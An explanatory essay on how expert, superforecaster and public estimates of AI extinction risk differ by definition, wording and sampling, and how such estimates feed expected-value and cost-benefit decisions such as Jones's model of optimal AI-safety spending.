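# How expert and public estimates of AI extinction risk should inform expected-value decisions

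## What a risk estimate does in a decision

AI extinction risk is the probability that artificial intelligence causes the death of all or nearly all humans by a stated date. No such event has ever happened, so most estimates come from asking people for their opinions, which differ. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, the median superforecaster (a generalist with a proven record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments) put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, according to the summary Hadshar wrote with the organisers.

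Suppose a finance minister has both numbers and is considering a proposal to spend public money on making AI safer. She could use the experts' figure, because they know the subject, or the superforecasters', because they have been right about other things. She could also average the two, work from the whole range, or decide that neither number is reliable enough to base a budget on. Each option has serious defenders. To choose among them, she first needs to establish what event the numbers describe, what sort of probability they are, and what she would multiply them by.

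### Which catastrophe

This literature discusses three outcomes, and writers don't always keep them distinct. Extinction is the narrowest. The tournament's organisers defined it as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects or control. It would include a world in which everyone survives but machines permanently run things against human interests. A global catastrophe, in the forecasting surveys, is the death of more than 10% of living people within five years, or more than 800 million of the roughly eight billion people alive today. Even the 1918 influenza would not qualify, since it killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, according to estimates cited in ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025).

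Other researchers use different thresholds. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions a proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. In a 2026 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a panel of 272 experts used a threshold of one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to reach it by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The lower threshold may explain much of the difference between these estimates and the tournament's 3%.

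A risk estimate can depend heavily on how severe an event must be to count. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median estimate for a global catastrophe caused by AI by the same year was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

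Changing the definition can also narrow or widen a disagreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people chosen because they disagreed about AI. It defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The worried group's median probability of this by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a gap of more than a hundredfold. The institute then asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The worried group's median was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%.

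A minister can go badly wrong by comparing one group's estimate of catastrophe with another group's estimate of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts. For extinction, the medians were 0.38% and 3%, so the experts' figure was about eight times as high. Comparing the superforecasters' catastrophe figure with the experts' extinction figure (2.13% and 3%) would suggest that the two groups more or less agree. They would seem to differ more than thirtyfold if the minister compared the superforecasters' extinction figure with the experts' catastrophe figure (0.38% and 12%).

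The year a forecast runs to matters just as much. Superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, so someone who uses a figure without knowing its year could misjudge the risk by a factor of thousands.

The categories should also be kept separate because each probability has to be multiplied by its own severity. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe the risk from a threat as its probability multiplied by its expected severity. Extinction kills everyone. A catastrophe that only just meets the 10% threshold kills a tenth as many people, so multiplying its probability by the whole population overstates the expected deaths tenfold. A permanent loss of control might kill nobody, in which case a sum that counts only deaths would value it at zero, which few people who worry about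 it would accept.

### Belief and frequency

When a car insurer expects 5% of customers to make a claim, that probability is a frequency observed in past claims. Researchers can partly base an estimate of extinction risk on past observations too, as long as the cause is natural. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has survived to conclude that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

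Advanced AI has no track record of that length, and no record of causing human extinction. The 0.38% and the 3% are degrees of belief, which express how confident somebody is. A person who honestly gives 3% should be as confident of AI extinction by 2100 as of drawing a red ball from an urn that holds three red balls and 97 white ones. She should also think $3 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event occurs, except that nobody would be around to collect. Beard and colleagues mention a market on human extinction at the forecasting site Metaculus, where users have to trade "in good faith" for that reason.

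A degree of belief should change with the evidence according to Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds by how much likelier the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a worrying laboratory result is four times as likely in a world headed for AI extinction as in one that is not. Someone who began at 3% has odds of 3 to 97, which become 12 to 97, or about 11%. Someone who began at 0.38% arrives at about 1.5%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, yet their estimates still differ about sevenfold. With plenty of evidence, their estimates would converge. Beard and colleagues point out that evidence about existential risks is so sparse that the starting belief has a disproportionate influence on the answer.

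Estimates based on recorded frequencies also depend on judgment, because someone has to decide which records count. Two research teams estimated the chance that laboratory work on influenza would set off a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, built on records of laboratory infections, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million, according to Beard and colleagues.

### Expected value, and the price of a small risk

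Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an $800 bicycle has a 5% chance of being stolen this year, the expected loss is $40. A better lock that halves the chance of theft would reduce the expected loss to $20, so it is worth up to $20 a year to an owner who cares only about average cost. If the lock costs $30 a year, she should not buy it. On a street where the chance of theft is 10%, the same lock saves $40 a year on average, and she should buy it. At that price, the lock is worth buying only if the chance of theft is above 7.5%. Two neighbours who estimate the chance at 1% and 6% should therefore both decide against the lock, even though one estimate is six times the other.

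The lock's value comes from the thefts it prevents, so the overall level of theft matters only because it affects how many the lock prevents. Likewise, an AI policy that cannot change the risk has no expected benefit from risk reduction, whether the risk is 0.38% or 30%. Hadshar makes the same point about using the tournament's forecasts to decide how to act. The minister therefore also needs an estimate of how much her programme would reduce the risk, which the headline surveys do not provide.

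She also needs to compare lives with dollars. Governments do this with the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate it. On average the risk would kill one of them, so together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life. Dividing one person's payment by the risk it removes gives the same figure ($1,000 ÷ 0.0001).

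The value of a statistical life measures how ordinary people trade money against small risks, for instance when they pay extra for a safer car. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains that it is not a price for a particular person's certain death. The $10 million used here is a round number. The agency's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, to be updated to the year of the analysis, while the US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. It is disputed whether any such value still applies when the risk is several percent and falls on everybody at once.

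If a programme cut AI extinction risk by a tenth, the experts' 3% estimate would imply a reduction of 0.3 percentage points. In a country of 50 million people, that is 150,000 expected deaths avoided, worth $1.5 trillion at $10 million each. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate would imply 19,000 expected deaths avoided, worth $190 billion. These figures ignore any discount for deaths that lie decades away. A programme costing $500 billion would pass the test on the experts' estimate but fail on the superforecasters', while one costing $50 billion would pass on both.

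### Medians and means

Both tournament figures are medians, meaning the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The choice between them hardly matters for people's heights, but it can matter a great deal for extinction forecasts, because most answers are near zero and a few are very high.

Suppose five forecasters answer 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 1% and 30%. The median is 0.4%. The mean is 6.3%, about sixteen times as large, and almost all of it comes from one person. Without that person, the mean falls to about 0.4%, while the median falls only to 0.3%. The median describes the typical respondent well and is little affected by a crank or a typing error, but it is also little affected by a lone forecaster who happens to be right. If the minister thinks each of the five is equally likely to have the correct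 probability, she should use the mean, which gives each figure one-fifth of the weight. If she thinks the 30% is a mistake, she should leave it out. She can't decide between these two views by arithmetic.

Another problem with medians, which Beard and colleagues raise about AI surveys in particular, is that the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Surveyors sometimes ask separately how likely superintelligence is and how likely extinction is if it arrives. Suppose three experts answer 90% and 2%, 50% and 40%, and 10% and 10%. Multiplying each expert's two answers gives overall risks of 1.8%, 20% and 1%, with a median of 1.8%. Multiplying the median first answer (50%) by the median second answer (10%) gives 5%, which is nearly three times as high.

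### When the probabilities are themselves in dispute

A casino owner can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but she and everyone else at the table know the odds for every number. Under deep uncertainty, by contrast, the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for calculating them. ÓhÉigeartaigh applies the term to human extinction generally, because anything that could cause it has been extremely rare or unprecedented.

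The gap between 0.38% and 3% looks much more like deep uncertainty than like roulette. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament's participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither side materially changed the other's view. Many forecasters hold a definite degree of belief even under deep uncertainty, but the minister has no reason that all sides would accept for adopting one person's belief over another's.

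### What the number is for

How much this matters depends on what she wants to use the estimate for. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish three uses: predicting an event to weigh the costs and benefits of acting on it, prioritising among risks, and coordinating people who have to work together. In regulation, an estimate can also trigger a rule.

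Setting a budget is the most demanding use of a risk estimate, because the justified spending is proportional to the estimate. If two estimates of the risk differ eightfold, so do the budgets they justify, as happened with the $500 billion programme.

Ranking two risks requires knowing only which is more probable. Rowe and Beard observe that this may be enough for policymakers to work with, even if they don't know how probable either catastrophe is. A ranking can stay correct despite large errors in the estimates, as long as the errors all go in the same direction. But it can change depending on which outcome is meant. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 put AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction (0.38% against 0.074%) but below it as a cause of global catastrophe (2.13% against 4%).

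To apply a rule with a threshold, a decision-maker needs an estimate that falls on the correct side of it, so the precision required depends on where legislators set the threshold. If a law required a licence for any technology with an extinction risk above 0.1% this century, both groups' medians would exceed the threshold, and the minister would not need to decide which group to believe. If the threshold were 1%, it would fall between the two medians, and her decision would depend on which group she believed.

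Of the uses of a risk estimate, coordinating a debate requires the least precision. Rowe and Beard suggest that agreement on an upper or lower bound, even an extreme one, may be enough for people to accept that a risk is important and start working on it. They also object to treating wide ranges as signs of ignorance. One published estimate puts the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. Rowe and Beard think the 7% upper end is itself a reason to pay attention, though readers may dismiss such a wide range.

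Rowe and Beard warn that people produce many estimates to draw attention to a problem or to justify more research, and that others then misapply them to resource allocation without checking whether they are fit for it. Policymakers and journalists also tend to reduce a range to its middle or one of its ends, partly because costs and benefits are hard to calculate without a single figure.

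## What experts, forecasters and the public have estimated

Since 2022, typical answers in surveys about the danger from AI have ranged from 1 in 30 million to about 70%, but the questions almost all differed. Some respondents estimated the chance of extinction, some the chance of permanently losing control of AI, and some the chance of a catastrophe that most of humanity would survive.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
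|---|---|---|
| AI experts on a standing panel, May to June 2026 | Global catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 89 people at a public talk on AI risk, March 2026 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no end date | Median in the 40–60% band before the talk, 60–80% after it |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI, by 2100 | Mean about 3% |
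| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 272 experts on AI risk, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a collapse of democracy and rights, within five years | Mean above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |
| 1,321 researchers who publish on AI, October 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no end date | Median 5%, mean 16% |
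| 29 AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | Median 3% |
| 88 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 912 college graduates, polled for the tournament | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | Median 2% in percentages, 1 in 30 million in odds |
| A sample of the US public | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | Median about 15% |

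### The latest surveys

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI is to directly cause a global catastrophe if AI progress is slow and if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert's estimate for 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. For 2030, the estimates were 0.08% and 1%.

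Each of these estimates is conditional on its scenario, so neither is the experts' overall estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 30% likely, and counts everything else as slow progress, would estimate the risk by 2100 at 4.4% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%). The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the same outcome at 12%. The lower figure seems more likely to reflect a different mix of experts than a field reassured by four years of fast progress.

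The panel also disagreed about what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. In the rapid world, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Forecasters who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate from AI. So if two forecasters both expected a terrorist to use AI to design a virus and start a pandemic, only one of them might count it as AI risk.

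People who work on existential risk give much higher numbers. Before the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, a small meeting for leaders in that field, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Much of that probability may be for disempowerment rather than extinction. One respondent put extinction itself below 10%. Another would not count a future without humans as they exist today as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

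The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, the median among researchers who publish on AI. This is unsurprising because someone who put the risk at one in a million would probably have chosen another career. The leaders may still be right, since some presumably took up the work because they had investigated the danger and found it real. But the survey doesn't show how much of their estimates comes from what they learned on the job and how much from the beliefs that led them to it, so the finance minister shouldn't treat their 59 answers as 59 independent pieces of evidence.

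Attendees' high estimates did not determine their priorities either. The organisers asked whether the field should put more or less effort into various risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Attendees leaned slightly towards less effort (−0.14) on takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and clearly towards more effort (+0.78) on the risk of people using AI to seize power.

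The 272 experts in the Queensland and MIT study were asked about catastrophe, a much lower threshold than extinction. A cyberattack that cost over $100 billion and killed nobody would count. *Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence* describes the method as a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers between rounds. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic steps to reduce the risks, the number of risks they gave a better than 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026).

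That comparison is more useful for a cost-benefit analysis than a headline probability, because it concerns the difference policy makes. It is still crude, since a risk would drop off the list whether it fell from 11% to 9% or from 40% to 1%.

In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). AI's share is close to the 3% from the tournament's AI experts, though their figure is a median.

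### The older surveys

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 2,778 of them took part, more than in any earlier survey of AI researchers that they knew of. AI Impacts assigned each respondent at random to one of three questions about extinction:

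- 1,321 people estimated the probability that progress in AI would one day wipe out humanity or disempower it in a way that was "similarly permanent and severe". Their median was 5%. Their mean was 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.
- 655 people estimated the probability of the same outcome within the next 100 years. Their median was also 5%.
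- 661 people estimated the probability of the same outcome coming about through human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%.

Every respondent also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The median share for "extremely bad" effects, with human extinction as the example, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Opinion in the field may have been that stable, or people may write 5% when they want a number that is small but not dismissive. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, and its *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists the results as coming soon.

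According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament's 169 forecasters stopped updating their answers even earlier, on 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Besides the AI experts and superforecasters, the tournament included specialists in nuclear and biological risk, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, and 15 general experts on existential risk, whose median was 4.75%.

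The medians are imprecise because the groups are so small. Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters'. These intervals show how much each median might have moved if the organisers had recruited other people of the same kind, not how likely the true risk is to lie inside them. The eightfold gap between the groups is also rough, since the two intervals overlap.

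### Whether the public worries more than the experts

Public estimates vary widely between polls. College graduates in the tournament's public survey gave a median probability of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100, a little below the AI experts' figure and well above the superforecasters'. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a median of around 15% among US respondents for the same outcome and date, about five times the AI experts' figure.

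The most common answer in the Rethink Priorities poll was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. Some of the high answers may express fear and others may express uncertainty, but we can't tell which from the median.

For smaller disasters, the public gave the lowest estimate of the three groups. In the panel's ninth wave, the median probability of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' high estimate also makes it harder to attribute their low extinction figure to general optimism about AI, although the tournament and the panel took place almost four years apart.

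Polls without numerical estimates are no easier to interpret. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race. When other pollsters asked that year for the most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. A person could consistently think that AI is somewhat likely to cause extinction and that nuclear war is more likely to, so neither poll shows what probability the public would give to AI extinction.

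The public's answers can also change quickly. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The moderator, Kestin, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, which took about an hour. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, nobody raised it and two lowered it.

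The survey respondents had chosen to attend an evening talk about extinction, and were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The lowest option was "under 5%", so anyone who agreed with either the superforecasters or the AI experts would have ticked the same box.

### Disagreement inside the groups

People within each group disagreed more than the medians suggest. Among the tournament's superforecasters, the highest estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. One extreme answer can produce a ratio like that, but the range was still wide with the extremes trimmed. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of the tournament's experts and superforecasters gave estimates from about one in a million to 37%. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly from 1 in 1,000 to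 near certainty. That range is much wider than the eightfold gap between the two groups' medians.

Six of the seven zeros came from superforecasters, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can move someone who starts at a probability of zero, but most of the seven probably meant only that the risk was too small to bother with.

A minister who decides to follow the AI experts therefore still has to choose which estimate to use. The 29 experts' answers ranged from a remote possibility of extinction to near certainty. The 3% is their median, and other ways of combining the answers give other results.

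The ratio between the groups' estimates also shrinks at later dates, even though the difference in percentage points grows. The AI experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%), about 37 times for 2050 (1.1% against 0.03%) and eight times for 2100. The difference was 0.02 percentage points for 2030, 1.1 for 2050 and 2.6 for 2100. Expected value depends on this difference, so for someone setting a budget, the disagreement matters most at the later dates.

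Two findings may help explain why people with similar training disagree so much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the same research found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

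Exposure to the subject doesn't seem to change the field's typical estimate much, though it may help explain why particular people disagree. If exposure were the main cause of high estimates, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject should give noticeably lower ones. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers.

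Karger and colleagues found that the tournament participants who believed most strongly in AI risk overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts of that risk would be.

### What the wording does

The tournament's organisers were surprised by how much the question's wording affected people's estimates. The 912 college graduates had answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. They also provided ten example probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a fair coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president.

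This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. Each figure is several hundred thousand times lower than the earlier one. In the earlier example of a programme that cuts AI extinction risk by a tenth in a country of 50 million people, the implied benefits would be $1 trillion using the public's 2% estimate, but about $1.7 million using its estimate of 1 in 30 million.

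One of these formats could still be closer to what people believe. The argument for odds is that very small probabilities are hard to express as percentages. Most people see percentages in elections and weather forecasts, where nearly all of them lie between 1% and 99%. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% or 5% because those look small. People are used to odds for lotteries and freak accidents, so they can express a tiny probability more naturally that way.

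However, the examples may have lowered the answers, just as percentages may have raised them. Respondents who had just read about lightning and future presidents put the risk at 1 in 15 million, close to the odds for the presidency. The organisers had also changed the format and the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Using the odds format with everyday examples, or percentages with rare ones, would help to separate the two effects.

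The low figure is also hard to believe as a considered view. If the chance of extinction from all causes stayed at 1 in 15 million per 78 years or so, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. It seems more likely that most people had no number in mind before the pollsters asked, and that they built one from cues in the question. If so, neither format measured a belief people already held, and neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million should be used as the public's estimate in a cost-benefit analysis.

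It is less clear how far this applies to experts. The experts and superforecasters in the tournament had their own anchors, since their background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them 5%. AI Impacts doubts that the AI authors wrote 5% when they meant something minuscule. Someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and those answers would have to be mistakes too. And if examples of rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought longer about the subject should give lower answers than the rest, since they had probably seen such examples.

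These are good reasons to think rounding did not create the 5%. They are weaker evidence against anchoring, because a researcher could have picked up the figure from years of hearing it. As far as AI Impacts knows, the collapse in estimates has happened only once, among laypeople.

AI researchers' answers do depend on wording, though. The median estimate was 10% for extinction through loss of control, but 5% for extinction from AI in any way. One person couldn't consistently give both answers, because the second outcome includes the first. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the wording is the most likely explanation. The mention of losing control may have brought a vivid story to mind.

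Their forecasts of AI progress varied even more with the question's wording. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when every occupation could be fully automated. These events seem nearly the same, yet the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A minister should probably treat the AI authors' 5% as anything from 2% to 10%, and even that range assumes that asking for odds would not have produced a far lower figure.

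### Who answered and who declined

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents also had to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will be built, which not every researcher accepts.

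That criticism applies to the question about long-run effects, which included the assumption, but not to the three questions about extinction, which didn't. The results don't suggest that the assumption inflated the estimates. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9% with the assumption, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment was 16.2% without it. These figures aren't directly comparable, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes in the long-run question, which may have lowered their answers.

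Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully. This objection is harder to answer, because the survey did not ask them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

AI Impacts largely accepts this. It describes the forecasts as rough estimates and thinks that dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. It defends the survey on the grounds that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the results showed that this was false. It also argues that any policy on AI relies on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down. The survey is good evidence that worry is common among AI researchers, but not that the risk is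 5%.

Even the claim that worry is common depends on who replied to the survey. AI Impacts heard back from 15% of the people it contacted. In a reply to Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader argued that unconcerned researchers may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't generally do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that the respondents were more junior, or more eager to be heard.

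AI Impacts has several replies. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid participants $50 to attract people with no special interest in the subject. About 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few quit because of the questions about extinction. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than others to respond and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would have reduced the survey's overall estimate.

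This makes a large bias unlikely, but even a small one could change the median. In the question about long-run effects, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more. At least half of everyone AI Impacts contacted would have to hold that view for the whole group's median to be 5% or higher. Respondents were 15% of those contacted, so they supply 8.7 of the necessary 50 percentage points. The other 41.3 must come from the 85% who did not respond, so about 49% of non-respondents would have to hold that view, compared with 58% of respondents. If only 45% did, the whole group's median would be below 5%.

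Correcting for non-response could plausibly lower the AI researchers' median from 5% to 3%, a small change compared with the effect question wording can have. Non-response probably can't explain the tenfold gap between AI researchers and superforecasters, because non-respondents would have to be far less worried than respondents to bring the median down to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

### Why few researchers name extinction as their main worry

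A later survey seems to contradict the AI authors' 5%. In June and July 2024, researchers at University College London surveyed people who had recently posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.4% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

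A person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something else, just as a homeowner might insure against a 5% chance of flooding in the next 30 years but worry most about a roof that already leaks. The London researchers asked people to choose one concern, while AI Impacts asked for a probability. If every AI researcher put extinction at exactly 5% and worried most about misinformation, 0% would choose existential risk in the London survey, and the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey would be 5%.

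In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more.

The 3.4% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0% of the answers, and "disempowerment" was another with 1.0%. The team could have put a fear of losing control of AI in any of the three. Together they make up at most 8.4%, which is still a small minority but close to the share for misinformation.

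O'Donovan and colleagues, the London team, object to probability questions in general. They argue that asking researchers to forecast extinction treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They see their results as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative dangers. But a list of main worries can't show that a danger is speculative. It records what people think about most, and a rare disaster will usually rank below a common nuisance, even if the disaster has the larger expected harm.

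Non-response is also a bigger problem for the London survey. Its reported response rate is 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which matches the 4,260 responses analyzed from 99,516 invitations. The survey offered no payment and ran only in English.

Around half of the survey's respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, broadly meaning AI as capable as humans at most tasks, is inevitable. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Some of the disagreement about extinction may therefore be about whether machines that could cause it will ever exist, which a median probability does not show.

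## The case for a standard cost-benefit analysis

The finance minister could put the experts' estimate through the same cost-benefit test that she would apply to air pollution or unsafe roads. Economists who take this approach conclude that governments should spend far more on AI safety, even if those governments care only about people alive today.

At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than US GDP per person (about $86,000). Spread over 20 years, that amount is between 5% and 6% of GDP a year. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares this with the US response to Covid-19, a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The country gave up nearly 4% of its GDP, mostly by staying at home. Jones acknowledges that few people think 4% was the ideal amount, but he uses it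 to show that a rich country will accept a large loss of income to avoid a risk of that size.

### Trading consumption for safety

Jones, an economist at Stanford, then builds a model to find the best amount to spend on reducing the risk from AI. A typical person divides her income between consumption and reducing that risk. At the end of a period, ten years in the main case, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, in which case people enjoy the rest of their lives. The model assumes that AI will be developed, though Jones had asked in an earlier paper whether its benefits justify the risk.

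She should keep adding to safety spending until the last dollar costs her as much in lost consumption as it gains her in expected future life. Economists call this the first-order condition. Jones rearranges it as follows:

*share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure for effectiveness and 1% for the risk. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so she should spend a little under 2% of her income on safety.

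This shortcut treats effectiveness and risk as fixed, although both change as spending rises. In the full calculation, Jones assumes that half of the 1% risk can't be removed at any level of spending, and that each year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves what remains of the other half. He also lowers the value of life, because a 40-year-old who now has 40 years to live will have only 30 when the danger arrives. After a discount of 1% a year, her remaining life is worth about 122 years of consumption. In the model, each dollar also matters more as people get poorer. If consumption falls by 10%, the next dollar is worth 23% more, so optimal spending never gets close to all of income.

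With these values, the optimum is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. It is 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if the risk is 2%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the optimum falls to 5.9%. When Jones counted future people by adding one generation the size of today's population, it rose to 29.5%. More effective spending doesn't always justify a bigger budget. If a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the optimum falls to 12.5%, because less money is needed.

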